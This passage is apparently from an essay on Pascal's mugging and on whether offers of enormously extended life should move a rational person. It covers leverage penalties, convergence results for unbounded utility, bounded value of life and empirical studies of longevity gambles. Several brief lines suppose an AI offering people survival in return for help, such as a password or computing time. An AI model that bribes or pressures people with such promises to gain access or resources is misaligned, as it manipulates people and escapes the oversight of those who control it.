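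Baumann's remedy is to make Pascal's credence depend on the amount promised. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, accepts the remedy but says Baumann does little to justify it beyond calling a fixed probability "extremely implausible". The essay argues instead that no probability could cover every promise the mugger might make, since he could promise something that depends on an uncomputable number. It also claims, wrongly, that non-zero probabilities for infinitely many possible offers cannot have a sensible total. A quarter plus an eighth plus a sixteenth, and so on, adds up to a half.

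A LessWrong post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, raises the more serious difficulty that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any number of days. Pascal's credence in the promise should therefore depend on his credence in the magic, not on the number promised. Larger promises of money deserve more doubt because few people Pascal might meet in an alley have 20,000 livres, but that reason doesn't apply to a wizard who can grant any finite amount of happiness.

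Baumann could reply that a mugger who promises a quadrillion days claims more power than one who promises ten, so his claim cannot be more probable and is presumably less probable. That is true, but it only means that Pascal's credence should not rise as the promise grows. It could fall a little and then level off at his credence in unlimited magic, and he would still hand over his wallet.

### How fast credence has to fall

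Let p(N) be the chance that someone who promises N extra years can and will deliver them. Suppose that every year is worth the same, and that the chance falls as a power of the promise, so that p(N) = kN^(−a). The constant k sets the general level of trust, and a sets how fast trust falls as the promise grows. The expected number of extra years is then

N × kN^(−a) = kN^(1−a)

As N grows, this increases without limit if a is below 1, stays at k if a is 1, and shrinks towards zero if a is above 1.

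A listener might give a promise of 100 years a one-in-a-million chance of being kept. That promise is worth a ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes. The table compares what happens when the promise grows.

| a | Chance of 100 million years | Expected gain | Chance of 100 trillion years | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in a billion | 37 days | 1 in a trillion | 100 years |
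| 1 | 1 in a trillion | 53 minutes | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 53 minutes |
| 2 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 3 thousandths of a second | 1 in 10³⁰ | 3 billionths of a second |

If doing the favour means losing a day of happy life, a listener with a = 1/2 should accept any promise of more than about 75,000 years. The other two listeners should refuse every promise in the table.

A value of a just below 1 does not stop the mugger. At a = 0.9, he has to make the promised life ten billion times longer to multiply its expected value by ten, but he can do that by adding ten zeros to the number. At a = 1, he can still ask for a smaller favour, because a listener who values every offer at 53 minutes should agree to a favour that takes ten minutes.

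*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues against letting credence fall faster than the promise grows (a > 1). Suppose the mugger splits a request for $20 into 2,000 requests for a penny, each offering 1/2,000 of the reward. Someone whose credence falls that fast might accept every penny offer and refuse the $20 one, so relabelling the deal would change the decision even though the totals are the same. The objection is weak because small promises often do deserve more trust. Pascal reasonably trusted the mugger with 100 livres more than with 20,000, and someone who sees that the penny offers belong to one plan can judge them together.

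A cleverer attack on a = 1 comes from Hiller and Hasan. Their Pascal gives a promise of x days of bliss a chance of 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so every promise is worth less than a millionth of a day of bliss. Before he hears the number, he gives each x a chance of 1/2^x. The mugger then introduces his Boss and explains that, whenever he promises x days, 2^x of his colleagues silently promise the same. The 2^x promises cancel the 1/2^x chance of hearing x. Pascal must now add infinitely many terms that approach a millionth of a day each, and the total has no limit. He gives the story about the Boss one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but the total is still infinite after he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion.

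Pascal escapes the crowd's offer by putting 2^x into the denominator of his formula, and the mugger accuses him of inventing rules to keep his wallet. Pascal would have done better to apply his original rule to the total number of days promised. If 2^x people each promise x days, the total is x × 2^x days, and the original rule again makes the offer worth less than a millionth of a day.

The harder problem is to justify any value of a. With ordinary life extension, credence would eventually fall steeply as the promised life grew longer. Suppose a treatment stops ageing but leaves a 1-in-10,000 risk of a fatal accident each year. A patient has a 90% chance of living 1,000 more years, a 37% chance of living 10,000 and only about 1 chance in 22,000 of living 100,000. Length multiplied by probability peaks at 10,000 years, so a promiser who relied on this treatment would gain nothing by promising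 a longer life than that.

But the listener cannot be sure that the promiser relies on anything so ordinary. Suppose the listener assigns a credence of 10⁻³⁰ to the promiser having a power that works equally well for any length of life and using it as promised. Then p(N) never falls below 10⁻³⁰, and a promise of far more than 10³⁰ years has a large expected value, however steeply credence falls under every other hypothesis. The defence therefore needs a reason for doubt that also applies to such a power.

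### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. Yudkowsky (2013) developed it in *Pascal's Muggle* and called it a leverage penalty. Suppose one person's choice settles the fate of X people. Very few of those people can be in that position, so someone who has not yet looked at any evidence about who they are should put their chance of being that person at about 1 in X. Yudkowsky allows for chains of up to ten people's decisions, and for up to ten occasions that largely settle a person's fate, which raises the maximum chance to 100 in X. The chance still falls in proportion to 1/X, so a = 1.

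A person whose five dollars decides whether a googolplex people live (10 to the power of a googol, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰) must be extremely rare among all the people there are. This holds even though wizards who can save a googolplex people may be almost as common as wizards who can save a thousand, so it answers the objection that the same magic could deliver any sum.

A survival offer concerns one person's life, so the argument needs adapting. Yudkowsky notes that it can count any points in the network of cause and effect, not only people. In a natural version for lifespans, a life of N years has only a few years in which a single payment could determine all the rest. A year picked at random has about a 1 in N chance of being one of them, which again gives a = 1.

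I find no obvious error in that step, but it rests on a disputable assumption.

The argument treats the present as a random draw from all the years of a possible life. Someone could answer that a life of a quadrillion years also contains a quadrillion years in which to find oneself, so anyone alive should think long lives proportionally more likely. If that answer is sound, it exactly cancels the penalty on longer lives.

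The penalty also doesn't apply to some offers. The LessWrong post *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that it has no effect if the mugger threatens one person with suffering of intensity 3^^^3 instead of threatening 3^^^3 people. A mugger could likewise avoid the penalty by promising a single day of unimaginably intense bliss.

A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* describes another gap. A "Lord of the Matrix" runs simulated civilizations one after another and offers a few people in each a deal. For $5, he will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. If perhaps one person in a billion receives such an offer, then the chance of having such enormous influence is only one in a billion, however many simulations follow. Long lives can work the same way. Someone who must pay again every century to stay alive faces a decisive choice every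 century, so such choices are not rare in that life.

### When the mugger has evidence

In the main story of *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger asks for five dollars to save a googolplex lives, and the listener refuses because the chance of having so much influence is one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears a gap edged with blue fire in the sky, and his own image appears behind it. People in the next street scream, but the listener still refuses.

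This is correct by the listener's rule. Overcoming odds of one in a googolplex takes about a googol bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. No human could take in that much. However convincing an experience was, it would be more likely that the listener's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake it. So the listener has to go on believing that the offer is false, whatever happens.

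The same rule would interfere with science. Suppose a colleague shows the listener simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If the equations are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and the present generation could prevent this by destroying itself. A listener who follows the rule therefore concludes that the equations must be wrong.

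Yudkowsky thinks the problem may be less serious than it looks, because evidence can easily overcome the penalty when the numbers are merely large. He supposes that the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 10¹¹ people have ever lived on Earth. The starting chance of being one of the few who can affect that future is then around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome odds that low, and a person's eyes supply far more than that in a second. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty would make people start out absurdly pessimistic about affecting global warming, with odds of perhaps one in a trillion. But forty bits of evidence would bring those odds to about even.

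For the largest numbers, Yudkowsky looks at what the listener does instead of what the listener believes. Suppose the mugger promises to save 3^^^3 people, and the listener starts with a credence of 1 in 3^^^3. Then the sky opens, which is at least a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The credence rises to at least a billion in 3^^^3, so the expected number of lives saved is at least a billion. The listener hands over the five dollars while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. A promise to save 3^^^4 people would have the same expected value if the listener started with a credence of 1 in 3^^^4.

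If we apply evidence this strong to the a = 1 row of the table, a promise of 100 trillion years would have about a one in a billion chance of being kept and be worth 100,000 years. Making the promise a thousand times longer would add nothing to its value. The listener responds only to evidence, which seems right, but Yudkowsky was uneasy about someone paying when they think the payment has such a tiny chance of doing any good.

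Yudkowsky imagines reacting differently himself. If the sky opened, he would conclude that he had been wrong to give the claim such a tiny probability, and would start again. The mugger tries to exploit this by arguing that if evidence could persuade Yudkowsky, he must already give the claim a probability high enough for a lifetime's evidence to make it believable, and even that probability is vast when multiplied by 3^^^3. Yudkowsky refuses to pay and admits that his position is not logically consistent. He argues that nobody can work out all the consequences of their own beliefs, so a real shock, but not an imagined one, can properly lead someone to reconsider them. This is reasonable advice for people but hard to turn into a rule, and he described the whole problem as still open.

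The penalty also seems to reverse the usual order of reasoning. People normally decide what is likely and then what to do, but someone who adopts the penalty to avoid paying muggers chooses a belief to fit the action they want. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* concedes that this looks like motivated reasoning, but replies that Occam's razor has no better foundation. Someone who tosses a coin 99 times and always gets heads can expect another head only by assuming from the start that simple patterns are likelier, and they cannot justify this from experience without assuming it again. A commenter answers that many other starting assumptions would also make learning possible, so usefulness alone cannot single one out. Hanson's argument is better than a bare appeal to usefulness because it gives a reason, unrelated to muggers, to expect great influence to be rare.

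### Why simplicity is not enough

Solomonoff induction penalizes long descriptions, so even without a separate penalty for size it lowers the probability of most large numbers, which take many bits to describe. A typical hundred-digit number takes about 332 bits, which divides the probability by roughly 10¹⁰⁰. For numbers like this, probability falls about as fast as size grows, so a is close to 1.

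However, the mugger can choose one of the exceptions, such as a googolplex, which has a googol zeros but a very short definition. If including it in a hypothesis takes 100 bits, the probability falls by a factor of about 10³⁰ while the promise grows by a factor of 10^(10^100), so the effective value of a is almost zero.

Yudkowsky observes that the promise in Bostrom's dialogue, 10¹⁸ days of life, is small enough that he would happily give a random stranger less than 1 chance in 10¹⁸ of being able to keep it. Bostrom's Pascal may simply have set the probability too high at 10⁻¹⁶. But a lower probability would only have forced the mugger to name a larger number, and with two or more exponentiations he can name one too large for any penalty based on description length to offset.

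The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that the problem is not limited to muggers. He considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with what it has seen. Each probability is at least as large as the value given by a computable function, which is one that a program can calculate. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every option is undefined.

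The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Suppose all programs are listed in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces before stopping. B(n) exceeds any function that a program can compute for infinitely many values of n. For each n, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all the agent's past observations and then leads to a utility of at least B(n) in size, positive or negative. The probabilities of these hypotheses cannot shrink faster than some computable rate, so for infinitely many of them, the probability times the utility is at least 1 in size. Expected utility is the sum of such products, and a sum with infinitely many terms that large never settles on a value.

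An agent whose expected utility is an undefined sum cannot even work out that it should pay the mugger. *Tactics against antipascal mugging* remarks that paying is at least a possible solution to Pascal's mugging, though an unpopular one, whereas an undefined sum gives the agent no basis for choosing any action. More observations do not help, because the hypotheses that make the sum undefined are consistent with all of them.

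*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that the result also covers agents that act over time. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is infinite or undefined, and if utility has no lower limit either, it is always undefined. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this, such as ruling out some computable environments or using a utility function that no program can calculate. He suggests that the simplest is to bound utility.

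Later work has similar limits. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent based on Solomonoff induction, to a wide range of utility functions. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to it. In their setting every continuous utility function has an upper limit, so the proof does not cover one that counts each extra year equally, for ever.

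A leverage penalty avoids de Blanc's result, which assumes that probabilities have a computable minimum. The penalty lowers a hypothesis's probability as the promised outcome grows, and outcomes can grow too fast for any computable minimum to hold. Yudkowsky points out that the leverage penalty must be combined with a complexity penalty. Otherwise an agent could face a 1/N chance of saving N people, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1, and so on, each worth one expected life, and the total would still be infinite. With both penalties, each hypothesis's contribution is limited by its complexity, so the sum should converge.

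### Naming a larger number costs nothing

The mugger's words give his claim little or no support, even though people tell the truth more often than chance would predict, because they are what economists call cheap talk, a statement the speaker loses nothing by making and isn't bound by. In the standard model of cheap talk, from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender who knows a fact sends a message to a receiver who must act on it. The more their interests differ, the less the message can convey. In the model's best-known example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver to choose a number that is higher than the true one by a fixed amount. If that amount is a quarter or more, the receiver can learn nothing from the message and should ignore it. The mugger is an extreme case, because he wants the wallet whether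 or not his claim is true.

A liar can say "a million years" as easily as "a hundred", so stating a number is no evidence that the promise is true. A larger number may even make the promise less believable. Suppose that one promiser in a million is genuine, and that genuine promisers are equally likely to offer 100 years or a million. If nine out of ten liars have learned to offer a million years and the rest offer 100, then an offer of 100 years has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being genuine, and an offer of a million years has about a 1 in 1.8 million chance.

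That is a ninefold fall in credence for a promise 10,000 times longer, so the longer promise still has over a thousand times the expected value. In the formula, a is only about 0.24. Even if every liar named the larger number, the credence could fall only a little further. Cheap talk removes a reason to believe larger promises more, but something else has to make credence fall in proportion to their size.

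Hiller and Hasan add that the request itself is suspicious. Someone who could grant quadrillions of days of bliss would hardly need Pascal's wallet, but a thief would want it. By Bayes' rule, hearing the request should lower Pascal's credence that he is talking to a wizard. If wizards were a thousand times less likely than thieves to make such a request, the credence would fall by a factor of a thousand. But that factor would be the same however much the mugger promised, so he could offset it by promising a thousand times as many days.

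### Discounting weak estimates

GiveWell's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* suggests a way to make belief fall faster as a promise grows. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, wrote it mainly about estimates of how much good charities do. According to *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a critical reply, he starts from the view that very high returns are rare and that even unbiased estimates leave out the reasons why. He therefore treats an estimate as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior expectation based on experience.

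In the version quoted in the EA Forum post on dogmatism, experience suggests that the value of one's actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate X has a standard error of s, Bayes' rule then gives an adjusted value of

X / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 is adjusted to 5 if its error is 1, and to about 0.1 if its error is 10. A mugger's promise gives almost no information, so its error is presumably at least as large as the promise. If the two are equal, a promise worth 1,000 is adjusted to about 0.001, and a promise worth a million to about a millionth. The adjusted value shrinks as the promise grows, just as it does when a = 2.

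This is why a solid estimate of a modest benefit can be better than a shaky estimate of a huge one. *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates* reports Karnofsky's broader conclusion that any method is flawed if it relies only on rough estimates and gives no preference to better-grounded ones.

But the adjustment's success against the mugger depends heavily on the bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance that an action is worth more than 10 is about 1 in 10²³. The post on dogmatism questions whether experience of everyday decisions can justify such confidence about sorcerers from another dimension, and warns that similar reasoning would leave people unprepared for rare but important events. Karnofsky also suggests a log-normal prior, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the value. If the error is about as wide as the prior on that scale, the adjusted value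 grows roughly with the square root of the estimate. This corresponds to a = 1/2, so the mugger wins again unless the error also widens as the promise grows.

People can also make mistakes in their own calculations. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a conversation between Pascal and his friend Arnauld. Arnauld advises Pascal to allow for errors about his true expected utilities, and the two then discuss how far this would help him plan for future muggings.

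### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan propose a defence modelled on the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. It does not need credence to fall at any particular rate. In their dialogue, a Mysterious Stranger asks what would happen if Pascal refused. One of the other figures in the alley might then give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. This is outlandish, but so is the mugger's story, and the mugger has insisted that Pascal should not give zero probability to anything possible.

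The Stranger argues that the mugger has drawn attention to remote possibilities on only one side. For every unlikely reward that might follow payment, an equally unlikely and equally large one might follow refusal, so they cancel out. He compares this to the chance that the wallet will grow wings and land in a sink. If Pascal hands it over, it is more likely to land in the mugger's sink, and if he keeps it, in his own. Pascal has no reason to think either outcome more likely overall.

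On this view, Pascal ignores a small probability only when he has no reason to think either choice makes the outcome more likely. He still counts the slight risk that a car journey will worsen climate change, because he has no reason to expect an equal risk from staying at home. He also steps away from the mugger to avoid a blow to the head, because moving away makes one less likely.

This is convincing when the passer-by is silent. Nothing about a stranger's face suggests that giving them a wallet is more likely to bring aeons of bliss than keeping it. An explicit offer is different because it gives Pascal some information about one of the possibilities.

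In Bostrom's example, Pascal would give up one happy day for a chance of about 10⁻¹⁶ at 10¹⁸ more. He should pay if paying raises his chance of the reward by more than 10⁻¹⁸, which is 1% of 10⁻¹⁶. So for the match to justify refusing, his chances after paying and after refusing have to agree to within 1%. If the mugger promises 10³⁰ days and the chance stays at 10⁻¹⁶, they have to agree to within one part in 100 trillion.

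Yudkowsky had already rejected cancellation for this reason in 2007. *Pascal's Muggle* adds that even if help and harm were equally likely before the mugger spoke, he is not exactly as likely to promise help when he plans harm as when he plans to help.

Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's request is evidence against his having any powers. That lowers the probability that he has them, but not to zero. If he has powers, he is still presumably more likely to reward payment than refusal, because that is what he said he would do. Suppose paying therefore raises the probability of the reward by only 10⁻²². A promise of more than 10²² days is then enough to favour paying. The unseen benefactors could offset this only if Pascal had some reason to think that they favoured refusal, and the Stranger argued that Pascal had no reason to think they favoured either choice.

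A counter-offer shows the weakness more clearly. A second stranger could promise Pascal even more days for keeping his wallet. If Pascal's credence does not depend on the number, whoever names the larger number wins, as in Baumann's game. If a = 1, adding zeros to either promise changes nothing. Pascal then only needs to compare the evidence for the two promises, and if it is equally poor, keeping the wallet saves him 10 livres.

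An AI's offer of survival would usually be even less symmetrical than the mugger's offer. Someone who had watched the AI cure several diseases would have some evidence that it could extend life, but no comparable evidence that an unseen party would reward them for refusing the offer.

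## The case that extra life has limited worth

Someone who has watched an AI cure several diseases may find it hard to keep assigning a very low probability to its promise of a longer life, but they can still doubt how much the extra life would be worth. This defence changes u rather than p in the test p × u(N) > c. If the value of extra life has an upper limit, then beyond a certain point promising more years adds almost no value.

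### Slower growth and a ceiling

A ceiling is a stronger claim than diminishing value. Extra years can keep losing value forever while their total still grows without limit, as it does with logarithmic utility. A utility function with a ceiling is

u(N) = 1 − e^(−N/1000)

where N is the number of extra years. The first extra year adds about 1/1,000 to u, each later year adds about 0.1% less than the one before, and u never exceeds 1. All possible extra life is therefore worth 1,000 "undiminished" years, meaning years as valuable as the first. The table compares this function with a logarithmic one, ln(1 + N/1000), which starts out at the same rate.

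| Extra years promised | Worth in undiminished years, logarithm | Worth in undiminished years, ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 632 |
| 10,000 | 2,398 | 999.95 |
| 1 million | 6,909 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 34,539 | 1,000 |
| A googolplex | 2.3 × 10¹⁰³ | 1,000 |

Bostrom's mugger offers about 2.7 quadrillion years of life at odds of 1 in 10¹⁶. If the value of life grows logarithmically with its length, that offer is worth about 90 microseconds of life, and Pascal should keep his wallet. But the mugger can name a bigger number. At the same odds, a number of years about 12 billion digits long would make up for the happy day Pascal loses by handing over his wallet, and a googolplex of years would be more than enough.

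If extra life can never be worth more than 1,000 years, promising more years can't make up for tiny odds. A 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of endless life is then worth a 10¹⁶th of 1,000 years, or about 3 microseconds. The ceiling also removes the problem that any chance of living forever seems better than every finite life.

The ceiling protects much less when the odds are better. A one-in-a-million chance of endless life is worth almost nine hours, and a 1% chance is worth ten years. If helping an AI would be as bad as losing a hundred happy days, a person with this utility function should help once the chance of a very long life exceeds about 1 in 3,650.

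The function also determines which of the devil's trades to refuse. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%. A person with this ceiling accepts four trades, which give them a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years. They refuse the fifth because it would add less than 0.005% to the value of the prize, which is too little to make up for the lower chance. They would also refuse to swap what they have for a 99.5% chance of endless life. This makes them timid, but they can use the function to explain why they stopped after four trades.

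Beckstead and Thomas distinguish two claims someone might make with such a curve. One is that a life of a billion years is hardly better than a life of a million. The other is that the longer life is vastly better, but a rational person can be so averse to risk that the difference hardly affects their choices. Expected utility theory allows both, because the utilities it uses for risky choices need not match how good the outcomes are. Someone who makes the second claim doesn't have to show that long lives lose their value, but the claim requires extreme aversion to risk.

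### Where the ceiling should be

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that nobody knows where to set the limit on the worth of extra life. If it is too high, the agent still gives in to the mugger. If it is too low, an immortal agent might one day reach it, find every further action equally worthless and starve to death.

If extra life has limited worth, the exact limit matters little at the mugger's odds. Someone who gives the offer a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being genuine, and who would lose the equivalent of one happy day by paying, should refuse as long as the limit is below about 27 trillion years of life at full value. The limit matters far more at moderate odds. A 1% chance of endless life is worth one year if the limit is 100 years, but 100 years if the limit is 10,000.

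The worry about starvation applies mainly to a hard cut-off, because on the smooth curve every further year adds something. A person who has lived 10,000 extra years would make the same choices between longer and shorter lives as before, because the value of every remaining year has shrunk by the same factor. But life would be worth less to them compared with everything else. All the rest of eternity would be worth about 17 of their original days, so they might choose to die to avoid a few weeks of pain. That is strange, but less strange than an agent that stops moving because nothing matters.

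### Williams and the tedium of immortality

The best-known argument that life would lose its value is in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who drank an elixir of life. She is 342 years old and has stayed at the age of 42 for three centuries. Everything that could happen to a person of her character has happened, and she has become bored and cold. She finally refuses the elixir and dies.

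Williams did not think that death is normally a good thing. Some desires, such as the desire for food, matter only if a person is going to be alive. Others, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give a person a reason to stay alive. Williams calls these categorical desires.

Bernard Williams argues that the desires that give a person reason to go on living can't last for ever in a way that would make endless life worth wanting now. If the person's character stays much the same, they will eventually run out of things that someone like them has reason to do. If their character and aims keep changing, they may stay interested, but their life in the distant future will have little to do with anything they care about today.

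In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer replies that Williams overlooks pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove they can may never want to do it again. But the pleasures of food, sex, music and prayer come back after a while, and a person who varies them need not tire of them. Someone whose character stays the same can therefore have reasons to live forever.

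Fischer's reply seems right about boredom, but the worth of extra life may still have a limit. A person might enjoy their ten-thousandth concert as much as their first and still think another ten thousand would do little to improve their life as a whole. Williams's argument suggests that the value of life stops growing at some point, but not when. The promise might also include the right to die at any time, in which case a bored person could stop living.

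Beckstead and Thomas cite Williams but doubt that the value of extra happy years is bounded. Their argument from Harsanyi's theorem implies that anyone who uses expected utility to deal with this doubt is safe from the mugger only if they are certain that the value of extra life has a limit. Neither Williams nor anyone else has given grounds for that certainty.

### A fair coin and a second of misery

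Beckstead and Thomas also use a case without small probabilities to object to ceilings on value. In this case, the value of 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life is extremely close to the ceiling, and a fair coin decides the outcome of each option.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

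Option B offers 10⁷⁰ times as much happy life as option A in return for one more second of misery. But the value of 10¹⁰ years is already close to the limit, so the additional years add next to nothing. On the curve above, they are worth a fraction of a year with more than four million zeros after the decimal point. The extra second of misery can outweigh that, so a person with that utility function should choose A.

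A different curve would only make the problem recur at a larger number of years. For example, N/(N + 1000) has the same ceiling but approaches it much more slowly. Beyond 10¹⁰ years, it leaves about 53 minutes of undiminished life to gain, which is presumably worth a second of misery. If option A offered 10²⁰ years instead, the curve would leave only a third of a microsecond to gain, and A would again be the better choice.

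Defenders of a ceiling can reply that nobody can imagine 10⁸⁰ years, so intuitions about the case deserve little trust. Beckstead and Thomas allow a similar reply in defense of recklessness. Someone convinced by Williams might say that 10¹⁰ years contain everything a life can offer, so B adds nothing worth suffering for. That is consistent, but hard to believe if the added years are as happy as the first ones. Defenders can't blame the intuition on people's poor grasp of tiny chances, because the case uses a fair coin.

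A limit on value can even make unlikely benefits more attractive. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that its happy past was made up. With such a limit, it could be better to help a few people only in the unlikely event that the past was horrible than to help everyone alive if the past was as good as it seems.

The same thing can happen within a single life. Suppose a woman will almost certainly live another 20,000 years but has a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying tonight. She can choose either 1,000 extra years if she survives the night or one extra year if she would otherwise have died. With the value of life capped at 1,000 undiminished years, the first offer is worth about 41 seconds of undiminished life and the second about five minutes. She should therefore choose the second, even though it gives her only a tiny chance of one extra year and the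 first would almost certainly give her 1,000.

Finally, a limit on how good happiness can be does not protect against threats. Beckstead and Thomas observe that additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad. If there is no limit to how bad misery can be, the mugger can threaten Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion days of torment, and a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of that is as bad as 100 certain days. If there is a limit, someone facing a coin flip with 10¹⁰ years of torment on tails should accept 10⁸⁰ years instead in exchange for one extra second of happiness on heads. Few people would make that trade, so the defence is more plausible against offers of survival than against threats.

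### How people gamble with years of life

If extra years lose value quickly, people should often prefer a certain but shorter life to a gamble that offers a longer life on average. Some medical evidence fits this prediction. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery could offer a longer life expectancy than radiotherapy but carried an immediate risk of death, and the patients were very averse to that risk. When the researchers combined the patients' attitudes with survival data, radiotherapy appeared to be better for several of them.

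Their reluctance need not mean that they placed little value on later years. Wording alone can change such choices. In the experiment in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined having lung cancer and chose between the same two treatments. Their choices depended partly on whether the figures described the chance of living or the equivalent chance of dying. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* adds that a patient with a rule against suicide might refuse any gamble with a 50% chance of immediate death, and so look more averse to risk than they are.

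Later studies find that people differ widely. *Evidence on Individual Preferences for Longevity Risk* (2013) reports that roughly 75% of respondents in a US survey panel were not neutral about risks to the length of their lives, but that figure includes both people who like such risks and people who dislike them.

Eisenhauer and Principe, in *Measuring Aversion to Health Risks*, asked master's students about an illness that gave them a 50% chance of living one year and a 50% chance of living 25. In one version, the students gave the fewest guaranteed years they would accept instead of this gamble, which averages 13 years. Of 75 usable answers, 52% indicated an aversion to risk and 47% a preference for it. The gamble was worth one guaranteed year in 8% of answers and the full 25 in 16%.

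*Distribution of lifespan gain from primary prevention intervention* (Finegold, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 396 people in London, Leicester and Newcastle. Each chose between one certain extra year and a gamble with a 2% to 50% chance of ten extra years. Among those offered the 2% chance, 33% preferred it to the certain year, although the gamble was worth only 0.2 years on average. More people gambled as the odds improved, but many still chose the certain year when the gamble was worth five years on average.

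An argument by the economist Matthew Rabin shows why refusing a gamble may reveal little about the value of time. Suppose someone always refuses a coin flip that would add 11 hours to their life or take away 10, however long they expect to live. If they refuse because extra hours are worth less and less to them, each hour they might gain must be worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each hour they might lose. The value of an hour then falls to at most 10/11 of its earlier level with every 21 hours of life. After 175 days, an extra hour would be worth at most about five billionths as much as an hour at the start. This person should refuse any coin flip that risks 100 hours, however large the possible gain.

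Lipman and Attema (2019), in *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes*, tested this with 201 business students. In a hypothetical scenario about their own remaining lifetimes, 109 refused the gamble of gaining 11 hours or losing 10, but 183 accepted a gamble of gaining 10,000 hours or losing 100. Of the students who refused the small gamble, 94 accepted the large one, so their refusals cannot come from a rapid fall in the value of extra hours. A more likely explanation is loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

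*Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) measured the influences on people's choices separately and found that each extra year of life added almost the same utility. People avoided gambles on gains mainly because they were pessimistic about the probabilities.

These results are evidence against a steep fall in value over ordinary lifespans, but they cannot rule out a ceiling at much greater lengths. On the curve with a limit of 1,000 undiminished years, 25 extra years are worth 24.7 undiminished years, a difference no survey could detect. Such experiments also cannot test whether the second million years would matter as much as the first.

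### A coin flip for immortality

In a blog post, the economist Bryan Caplan (2018) imagines a fair coin that gives you healthy immortality if it lands heads and kills you instantly if it lands tails. Even if extra life has diminishing value, he finds it hard to believe that the rest of a natural life outweighs a 50% chance of eternity. Yet he suspects that almost nobody would flip the coin, and he shudders at the idea himself.

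He did not run a poll, and several of his readers disagreed. One, aged 25, would flip the coin "pretty easily". Another compared the flip to dangerous transplant surgery, which people with failing organs desperately seek. The economist David Henderson would flip at age 90, or maybe 85. Many others refused, and long odds do not explain their refusal.

A plausible ceiling doesn't explain their refusal either. On the curve used here, 40 remaining years are worth about 39 undiminished years and the coin flip is worth 500, so someone with 40 years left should flip the coin, and should accept any chance of immortality above about 4%. Refusing at 50% would make sense only if the ceiling were below about 58 undiminished years, which would make the first 40 years worth more than all the rest of eternity. Someone with a ceiling of 58 years would value Eisenhauer and Principe's gamble at a little under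 12 certain years, but nearly half of the students they surveyed valued it at more than 13.

Readers offered other reasons for refusing. Some said they would watch everyone they loved die. Others had families who depended on them, or wanted a way out if eternity became unbearable. One thought it sensible to distrust deals that sound too good to be true, especially ones with a 50% chance of death, but said he would flip the coin anyway. Several suggested that people discount the distant future. These refusals therefore show that people can turn down enormous extensions of life at good odds, but not that they see little value in living longer.

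Accepting the coin flip also means risking one's life immediately. An AI offering survival might ask only for a password or some computing time. Fear of sudden death would then give no reason to refuse, unless helping the AI could get people killed.

### Riches and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting, for society as a whole, to gain the benefits of advanced AI. No AI makes an offer in his models, but they show why a ceiling on the value of wealth gives little protection against offers of longer life.

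In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is then equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption, so another year of AI-driven growth is worth the danger. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and growth should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

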